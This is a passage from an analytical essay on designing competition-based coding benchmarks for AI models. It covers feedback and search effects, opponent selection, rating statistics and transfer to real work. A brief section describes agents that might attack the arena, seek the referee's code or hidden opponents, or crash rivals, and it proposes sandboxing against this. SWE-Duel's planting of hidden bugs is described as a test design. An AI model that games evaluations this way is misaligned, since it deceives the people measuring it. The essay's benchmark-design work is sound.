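All three models in the table started far below the average person. Given four hours and repeated feedback on their scores, two of them did better than the average person, and o4-mini's average score would have put it in the top 22.3% of people. The models did not change, so the gain did not come from greater ability.

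The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from feedback, because the longer runs also cost far more. In those runs, o4-mini cost about 175 times as much per problem and wrote more than 100 programs. If a model wrote 100 programs without seeing any scores, the best of them would still usually be much better than a single attempt. Comparing the longer runs with the best of 100 such programs, as picked by software, would show how much the model learns from its scores.

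More search helped even when the model already had feedback. In tests on ten of the problems, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the only model, a basic version of ALE-Agent averaged 1167 at about $8 per problem. Adding advice about standard methods such as annealing raised the average to 1264. Results improved on the short contests but got worse on the long ones, and with so few problems the small gain may be luck. Adding a search that developed many different programs side by side raised the average to 1879, at about $100 per problem. This version wrote about 1,000 programs, more than any person could write even in two weeks.

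Access to feedback does little for an agent that doesn't use it. OpenHands, a general-purpose scaffold, could run tests and open the visualisation tool. With o4-mini it averaged 859 on the same ten problems, compared with 1411 when the software made the same model keep refining for the full four hours. OpenHands often stopped early and spent less than a third as much. The CodeClash models also often submitted changes without testing them, although they could have.

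Ginsburg's results allow a rough comparison between training and search. On the 2025 olympiad problems, a small Nvidia model scored 130 points before special training and 291 after it. A method that repeatedly writes, evaluates and refines solutions then raised its score to 468, enough for a gold medal. The training added 161 points and the extra search 177, but the training came first and may have made the search more productive, so the two gains can't be treated as independent.

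Model ability also made a large difference. In ALE-Bench's one-attempt tests, GPT-4o averaged 585 and o3 averaged 1044 under the same conditions. OpenAI rose in the finals with a newer model and probably more compute, although nobody seems to have published the cost of either run.

### What carries over to a market with rivals

The paper on the 2025 delivery tournament concluded that people were better at long-horizon planning, reasoning about opponents and strategic optimisation. The AtCoder results overturn the conclusion about strategic optimisation for problems that a program can work on alone. Route planning is a standard kind of contest problem, so a current system with enough time and computing power could very likely write a better route planner than any of the students did.

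They also weaken the claim about planning, but less. In AHC 058 a program had to give up apples early to earn more of them hundreds of turns later, and ALE-Agent's program did this better than anyone else's. But it could simulate the whole game before committing to a plan. A delivery company can't, because it doesn't know which parcels will come next.

Planning over weeks is also largely untested. In ALE-Bench, the AI systems did better in short contests than in long ones, and ALE-Agent's best version averaged 2285 in short contests and 1474 in long ones. Imajuku and colleagues think this suggests that models struggle to match the more sophisticated solutions people find when they have a week or two. The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage, because they had four hours for every problem, however long the people had taken. Sakana AI still lists multi-day tasks as something its agents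 need to get better at.

The AtCoder contests don't test whether a model's program can handle an opponent. An opponent also makes feedback much harder to get. A contestant in a heuristic contest can run the old and new versions of a program on the same 1,000 inputs and see at once which is better. In a market, the result depends on the rivals, so the program's author first needs a good set of them to test against. A single win or loss also gives little information. If one version of a program wins 50% of its matches and the next wins 55%, each has to play about 800 matches for the difference to be twice its standard error, because √(2 × 0.25 / 800) = 0.025. Comparing profits would take fewer matches but would still require suitable rivals.

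The models in the delivery market got little feedback beyond error messages. Apart from fixing bugs, they wrote each program in a single attempt or revised it once, while ALE-Agent's most expensive version made about 1,000 attempts at each problem.

The tournament's results give a rough idea of what a little more search would have done. The best of each model's ten programs had a win rate 18 to 40 percentage points higher than that model's average. Anyone with a simulator and some opponents could have identified the best program without further help from the model. Choosing that program would have put GPT-5 ahead of the average student in the tournament but not the top five. Developing the best programs further, as ALE-Agent does, might have closed the rest of the gap if matches had shown which changes helped.

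All four models worked under the same conditions, so feedback can't explain the differences between them. But the students' lead over GPT-5 was much smaller than GPT-5's lead over the other three, so of the gaps in the 2025 result, the students' lead is the one that better feedback and more search could most easily have reversed.

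## What should a competition-based benchmark measure?

A competition-based benchmark should measure whether a model's programs follow the rules, how well they do against a varied field, how much they improve with practice, and which part of a losing program is at fault. No existing benchmark seems to measure all four. The design proposed below would, and other benchmarks have already tried most of its parts. The EPFL delivery market serves as the example because programs there have to plan routes, set prices and anticipate a rival.

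### Testing the referee and the programs

Every arena has a referee, the software that enforces the rules and declares the winner. A bug in the referee can make the wrong program win, so designers should test it before any model takes part. *InteractBench* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) did this for 322 contest problems in which a program must find hidden information by querying a judge program. In one of them, the judge holds a list of eight zeros and ones, and the program must find the third zero by querying the sums of parts of the list. Three queries are enough if the program halves the possibilities each time.

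For each problem, Li and colleagues gathered 15 correct programs and 30 faulty ones, half of which they made by slightly altering other programs. They accepted a judge only if it gave the right verdict on all 45. The automatic process failed for 31 problems, and experts had to step in. Designers of a delivery arena could also write faulty programs, such as ones that overload a van, never deliver the last parcel or bid late, and check that the referee catches each one.

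The same checks can measure the validity of the models' programs. Li and colleagues separate wrong answers from broken communication rules, excess questions and time-outs. Wrong answers were the most common failure, but the others were frequent enough to matter. For delivery programs, the benchmark could report the share that ran without faults on the first attempt, the share that did so after a fixed number of repairs, and why the rest failed.

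A competition-based benchmark should score playing strength separately from code repair, because a model can be good at fixing faults and still write weak players. ProxyWar (Peng et al.) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet repaired every fault that the unit tests exposed, while Mercury Coder, a model specialised in code, repaired none. Yet the two models won similar shares of their matches, 21.0% and 18.7% respectively.

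Combining validity and strength in one score hides whether a model wrote mediocre programs or good ones that sometimes broke. One leaderboard of model-written board-game players multiplies a model's average score by the fourth root of the share of its programs that worked. In July 2026, o3 had working programs for six of the eight games and an average score of 45.9. The multiplier, 0.75^(1/4) or about 0.93, lowered this to 42.7, so o3's score fell by only 7% even though a quarter of its programs didn't work.

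### Choosing the opponents

A win rate depends on which opponents the program played. Simple baselines provide reference points that stay the same from year to year, and they are most useful when each lacks one particular ability. A model whose programs lose to Naive, the one-van baseline, probably has trouble with routes. A model whose programs beat Naive and Honest but lose to ModelOpponent, which estimates its rival's costs, may be weak at predicting rivals.

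The human-written programs in a benchmark should cover the whole range of skill. Danassis and Goel used programs from 12 of the more successful students, so their tournament can't show where a typical student would have ranked. Including every working program from the class would show that. The designers should also reserve some opponents that models never face while practising, and base the final score only on those. They should split the opponents by author. In the pool that Kaisen Yang and colleagues collected, some contestants entered several versions of one program, and if versions of the same program end up on both sides of the split, the reserved opponents are not really new.

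A benchmark with fixed opponents tends to reward predictable programs. In the delivery market, each company sees its rival's bids after every task, so a good opponent could notice that ExpCostFixedBid always bids the same price and start bidding just below it. A pool of old student programs may include few opponents that do this, so the designers should write some.

InteractBench contains a simple version of an adaptive opponent. Where a problem's rules allow it, the judge chooses each reply to make the search as hard as possible while staying consistent with its earlier replies, instead of fixing the hidden answer in advance. A program that relies on lucky guesses therefore fails, while one with a sound method still finishes within the question limit.

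A benchmark could also measure how hard a finished program is to beat. After the model submits its program, a separate search gets a fixed number of attempts to write one that defeats it. In the Core War experiments by Kumar and colleagues, 1,000 attempts were enough to find a program that beat or tied almost any single human-written one. The number of attempts needed to find a weakness is therefore more informative than whether one exists.

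### Equal conditions

Rival programs should swap sides for a second match, as they did in the EPFL tournament. If both matches also use the same 50 parcels in the same order, a lucky run of parcels can't favour either program. Some games give the two sides different jobs. In Rollman, one of the Tsinghua contest games, one player collects beans while the other commands the ghosts that chase it. The benchmark should publish a separate result for each role in such games, since an average could hide the fact that a program plays only one role well.

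Hardware matters because a program that searches for good routes finds better ones on a faster machine. Peng and colleagues ran all of ProxyWar on one computer, limited each decision to 45 seconds, and ran each program as a separate process with its own memory limit. Without that separation, a program could win by using so much of the processor that its rival ran out of time.

A competition-based benchmark should vary feedback in fixed steps, because practice against a working game made a large difference to the agents that Huang and Xiao studied. Each model could write programs under three conditions: with error messages only, with the scores of practice matches, and with full match records and a choice of practice opponents. The models in the EPFL tournament mostly worked under something close to the first condition, so the gains from the other two would show how much a lack of feedback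 contributed to their defeat.

Compute is harder to equalise. AAArena does not limit how much text a model can process, and Kimi K3 used 1.5 million tokens on one game and 89 million on another. How much a model reasons can also change its results a great deal. On the board-game leaderboard, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 72.4 at its highest reasoning setting, at an average cost of $10.06 per program, and 53.9 at its medium setting, at $0.47 per program. Each entry had only about one program per game, so luck may account for some of the gap.

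Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Credit-Budgeted ICPC-Style Coding*, charge agents for what they use. Their benchmark, USACOArena, gives each agent 12 problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, a programming contest for school students, and a fixed budget of credits. Agents pay for the text their model generates, at a rate based on its market price, and for hints and test runs. Time can cost credits too. An agent can continue only while

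cost of actions + α × elapsed time ≤ budget

where α is the price of a second. Incorrect submissions add a penalty. Agents rank by the problems they solve, with more points for harder ones, and the credits they have spent only break ties.

Because of that last rule, an agent has little reason to save credits unless it is about to run out. The abstract emphasises that every second uses up credits, but Zhou and colleagues set α to zero in their main comparison because delays in the companies' online services would have distorted the times. Charging by market price also has a drawback, since a company that halves its price gets its model twice as much text for the same credits although the model has not changed.

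In all four contests, each run five times, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first and GPT-5-Codex second (both are 2025 models). Zhou and colleagues attribute this to strategy. Gemini tried many problems and accepted more wrong submissions, while GPT-5-Codex tried only those it was likely to solve. They argue that caution held GPT-5-Codex back because it scored up to 29 of a possible 54 points in single runs, while the leading agents averaged around 15. This is weak evidence of hidden ability, since the best of several runs will almost always beat the average. The difference in strategy does suggest that benchmark results should include how each agent used its budget.

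The simplest solution for the delivery market is to publish each model's strength at several budgets, such as $1, $10 and $100 per program. Readers could then see whether one model leads at every budget or only at the largest.

### How many programs, and how many matches

A model's win rate varies for two reasons. Individual matches involve luck, and the model writes better programs on some attempts than on others. If the model writes k programs and each plays m matches, then

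variance of the mean win rate = (program variance) / k + (match variance) / (k × m)

The program variance is the square of the spread (standard deviation) of the true win rates of the model's programs. For a model with an average win rate of p, the match variance is at most p(1 − p), or 0.21 when p is 0.7.

The EPFL results suggest a realistic value for the spread. Two programs from the same model and the same prompting method differed by a median of 18 percentage points. If win rates follow a bell curve, the median difference is about 0.95 times the spread, so the spread is about 0.19. With a rounded value of 0.2, the program variance is 0.04. These are the standard errors (the square root of the variance) for 2,000 matches in total:

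| Programs (k) | Matches per program (m) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 400 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 100 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.02 |

With only two programs from a model, the standard error of its win rate would still be 0.14 after a million matches, because almost all of the uncertainty comes from having so few programs. For a 10-point difference between two models' true win rates to be twice its standard error, a benchmark needs about 32 programs from each model.

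Writing a program usually costs far more than playing a match. If a program costs as much as c matches, a given budget buys the most precision when

m = √(c × match variance / program variance)

For c = 1,000 this is √(1,000 × 0.21 / 0.04), or about 72 matches per program. Beyond that, the money is better spent on another program.

The same principle determines what counts as one observation. In CodeClash, rounds in the same tournament tend to go the same way, so Yang and colleagues based their ratings on whole tournaments. The resulting uncertainties are 18 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 17 for GPT-5, whose ratings differ by 29 points. Treating the 15 rounds of each tournament as independent could have made the ratings look almost four times as precise (√15 ≈ 3.9) without adding any information.

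### From wins to ratings

To rank programs that have met different opponents, most arenas use the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Elo formula is one way of writing it. Each player i has a strength sᵢ, and

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(sⱼ − sᵢ))

Software then finds the strengths that make the observed results most probable. At the best fit, each player's expected number of wins equals the number it actually won. For example, if A wins 75 of 100 matches against B, A's strength exceeds B's by ln 3, or about 1.1. Multiplying by 400/ln 10, or about 174, converts this into a lead of 191 Elo points.

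No finite rating fits a program that has won every match. In AAArena, Kaisen Yang and colleagues handle this by adding one imaginary draw against an opponent of average rating. If all the opponents have the same rating, a program that wins 100 matches out of 100 is rated 921 points above them, and one that wins 1,000 out of 1,000 is rated 1,320 points above them. The second program has played more matches but may be no better than the first, so ratings at the top mean little until the designers find an opponent that can beat the top program.

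Strategies that counter one another cause a more serious problem. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 80% of the time, and that every pair plays 100 matches. Each program wins 80 matches against one rival and 20 against the other, so it wins 100 of its 200 matches. Equal strengths predict exactly 100 wins for each program, so the fit gives all three the same rating and predicts an even match for every pair, although each pair is lopsided. More matches would not help, because a single number per program can't represent a cycle.

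Publishing the results for every pair lets readers see cycles. Software can also compare each pair's results with the rating model's prediction. In 100 matches between equal opponents, luck rarely moves the win rate more than 10 points from 50%, so an 80% win rate between two equally rated opponents shows that the ratings don't accurately predict that pair's results.

Elo ratings also assume two players per match. If three delivery companies bid for each task, the benchmark needs a system such as TrueSkill, which can update ratings from the finishing order of any number of players. It models each player's skill as a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. After a match, it raises μ for players that did better than expected and lowers it for those that did worse. Upsets change the estimates more than expected results do, and a player's μ moves further when σ is large, meaning that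 the player's skill is still uncertain. σ usually shrinks as a player completes more matches.

ProxyWar's ranking score is μ − 3σ. A program with μ = 30 and σ = 1 scores 27, ahead of one with μ = 32 and σ = 3, which scores 23. But σ shrinks with every match even if the model never writes another program, so a small σ doesn't mean that the strength of the model's typical program is known precisely. TrueSkill can't represent cycles either, since it also places each player on a single scale.

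CodeClash shows that adding players can make a game's results closer and less stable. Yang and colleagues ran 20 Core War tournaments with six models at once and rated the models with TrueSkill. The ranking was similar to the one from two-player tournaments, except that GPT-5 and Grok Code Fast swapped places. But the winner changed from one round to the next 48.4% of the time, compared with 18.2% with two players, and the winner took 28.6% of the points on average instead of 78.0%. When results are this close, it takes more tournaments to separate the models.

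### Measuring improvement

A final ranking doesn't distinguish models that start strong from models that improve during the competition. The benchmark can separate them by playing every version of a model's program against the same reserved opponents. *LLM Skirmish* also played every version against the same field, but its opponents were not reserved. Elo ratings show the gains of strong programs better than win rates do, since going from a 90% to a 95% win rate is worth 130 Elo points, while going from 50% to 60% is worth 70.

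Some apparent improvement comes from having several tries. If win rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across programs, the best of five unrelated programs should have a win rate about 23 points above the average, and the best of 16 about 35 points above.

A control group, which ALE-Bench lacked, would measure how much of the gain comes from taking the best of many attempts. It would consist of the same number of programs written by the model without feedback, with the best one selected. Only the gain beyond the control group's counts as learning. The benchmark should also publish the rating of the last version beside that of the best, since a user who can't run a tournament will usually get the last.

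### Finding the part that fails

A loss in the delivery market does not show whether the routes, the prices or the predictions about the rival caused it. Danassis and Goel's separate route-planning exercise can't show how many auctions a better planner would have won.

Designers could find out by replacing one part of a program and playing the matches again. The rules would have to divide every program into two functions. The planner takes a list of parcels and returns a set of routes with their cost. The bidder receives a new parcel, asks the planner for the cost with and without it, and returns a price. The designers supply a reference version of each, perhaps from one of the best student programs. These invented win rates show how the results might look:

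| | Model's bidder | Reference bidder |
|---|---|---|
| Model's planner | 35% | 40% |
| Reference planner | 60% | 75% |

Replacing the planner raises the win rate by 25 points, while replacing only the bidder raises it by 5. The model's main weakness is therefore its routes. Its bidder is weak too, since the reference bidder adds 15 points once the routes are good. The reference bidder helps little with the model's planner because the cost estimates it uses to set prices are too high. An experiment that replaced only the bidder would have wrongly suggested that the model's bidding was nearly as good as the reference.

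The same programs appear in all four cells, so comparing the cells cancels most of the chance variation in which programs the model wrote. The experiment therefore needs fewer programs than a comparison between two models would.

Testing opponent modelling requires a different replacement. The arena records which parcels the rival has won, so it can compute the rival's cost for the next task with the reference planner and pass it to the model's bidder. If the win rate rises, the program's estimate was poor. If it stays the same, the program either already estimated well or doesn't use the estimate. Giving it a deliberately wrong cost would distinguish these two cases, because a program that uses the number will change its bids.

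This method forces every program into the same structure, but a clever program might plan and bid in one step, for example by choosing a price while it searches for routes. The benchmark could let models enter programs of any structure in the main tournament and require separate planning and bidding only for this test.

### Are arenas too unlike real software?

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that CodeClash's arenas are smaller and more self-contained than most real software, and Peng and colleagues say much the same about their games. A program for the delivery market is a few files that one person can understand. Most professional work involves large projects, unclear requests and other people, and arenas don't test how well a model handles these.

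One answer is to run the competition on real software. *SWE-Duel* uses 15 open-source projects in five programming languages, including the web framework Flask and the C library cJSON. One agent, Red, adds a feature to a project and hides a subtle bug in the same change. The other, Blue, reviews the change and has to fix the bug without breaking the feature. Blue wins if the project's existing tests, the new feature's tests and the hidden tests for the bug all pass. The agents alternate roles during a match.

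This makes the opponent a source of new tasks. A model can't have memorised a bug that another agent has just invented, and the tasks should get harder as the agents that write them improve. *SWE-Duel* also treats the same model in two scaffolds as two entrants, so its ratings can show how much of a result comes from the scaffold. The software is public, but no results seem to be available yet.

However, SWE-Duel measures only part of ordinary work. Blue knows that every change contains a bug, whereas a real reviewer has to decide whether there is one and loses time to false alarms. The designers could mix in changes without a bug and penalise Blue for breaking them. Blue's result still depends on tests, which have the same weaknesses here as elsewhere, although the hidden bug gives them something specific to check.

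Another reply is that some real software competes, such as programs that bid for advertising space, trade shares or set prices. For these programs, competing in an arena is closer to the real job than patching a public project is. For most other software, we would need evidence that arena results carry over.

### Leaks, unbalanced fields and cheating

Once a benchmark is public, its best strategies can end up in the next model's training data. Peng and colleagues argue that memorised programs help less in a competition because these programs face varied opponents and strict time limits. This is true of brittle programs, but a model that had memorised the strongest program from a fixed set of competitors would start near the top of the ranking.

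New tasks, such as the Tsinghua contest's yearly games, are a better defence. Li and colleagues plan to update InteractBench every six months. Designers can also change a rule and see how far results fall. In the delivery market, they could pay the winner the second-lowest bid instead of its own. For a task that doesn't affect later ones, the best bid is then the true cost, because the bid decides who wins but not how much the winner receives. A model that understood the new rule would stop adding a profit margin on such tasks, while one that repeated a familiar strategy would keep adding it.

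Results also depend on who else entered. Return to the three programs that beat one another in a cycle, and suppose that somebody enters an exact copy of B. Identical programs win half their matches against each other. The average win rates are now:

| Program | Against A | Against B | Against the copy of B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 80% | 80% | 20% | 60% |
| B | 20% | – | 50% | 80% | 50% |
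| C | 80% | 20% | 20% | – | 40% |

A now leads C by 20 points, although neither program has changed. Real fields also contain near-copies. Giving each author the same total weight removes most of the effect. The benchmark should also recompute its ranking with random parts of the field left out. If two models often change places, the benchmark shouldn't rank one above the other.

Agents may attack the arena instead of playing well, much as some game unit tests. Peng and colleagues restrict each program's access to files and the network, and penalise violations or treat them as forfeits. The agent that writes the program also needs limits, since it could look for the referee's code or the reserved opponents. Running the final matches on a machine the agent has never had access to prevents the easiest attacks. The rules should also state what counts as cheating, for example that a program may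 bid below cost to deprive a rival of good parcels but may not make the rival's program crash.

Running a competition-based benchmark takes less time and money than it might seem. At the average of 75 minutes that Yang and colleagues report, CodeClash's 1,680 tournaments come to 2,100 hours, not the 2.4 million they give as the total. Each model had a limit of $1 per round, so the models can't have cost much more than $50,400 in total, and they almost never reached the limit. Later tests are cheaper against a fixed set of opponents. Adding a ninth model to CodeClash would take 480 tournaments, ten against each of the other eight models in each of six arenas. With fixed opponents, having the new model write 20 programs for each arena would take 120 sessions, and the matches would cost little.

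### Testing whether arena results carry over

The easiest check is whether model rankings in one arena predict rankings in another. Across the 15 pairs of CodeClash's six arenas, the average rank correlation for its eight models is 0.61, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation is 0.92 for Halite and RoboCode but only 0.19 for Core War and poker. The average is probably lower among the strongest models, because some of the eight are clearly weak and do badly in almost every arena. If results in one arena barely predict results in another, they are unlikely to predict much about work on a company's software.

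The next step is to compare arena results with real work. Researchers would need the arena rating and the unit-test score of each model, together with an outcome from practice, such as the share of its patches that maintainers accept. A plain correlation between arena rating and outcome isn't enough, since better models tend to do better at everything. The question is whether the arena adds anything to the tests, and the partial correlation measures this:

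partial r = (r₁ − r₂r₃) / √((1 − r₂²)(1 − r₃²))

Here r₁ is the correlation between arena rating and outcome, r₂ between arena rating and test score, and r₃ between test score and outcome. If these are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8, the partial correlation between arena rating and outcome, controlling for test score, is 0.12/0.48, or 0.25. An arena that seemed to predict real work quite well would then add only a little to the predictions from inexpensive tests.

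Detecting such a small contribution takes many entrants. With 20 models, the standard error of the partial correlation is about 0.25, as large as the correlation itself. With around 65 entrants, the correlation would be twice its standard error. Counting each combination of model and scaffold as an entrant, as *SWE-Duel* does, would help less than it seems, because one model's results in four scaffolds are not independent.

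Correlations also can't show that the abilities an arena measures cause good software. A randomised trial would be stronger evidence. Researchers could choose two models with equal unit-test scores and very different arena ratings, and assign them at random to teams building software with a measurable goal, such as cutting a real delivery company's driving costs. If the teams with the higher-rated model did better, both on this task and on software that does not compete with anything, arena results would deserve weight in choosing a model for general work. If they did better only on the delivery task, the arena would be a good test for software of that kind. If they did no better on either, the arena rating would not have been useful for choosing between models with equal test scores.
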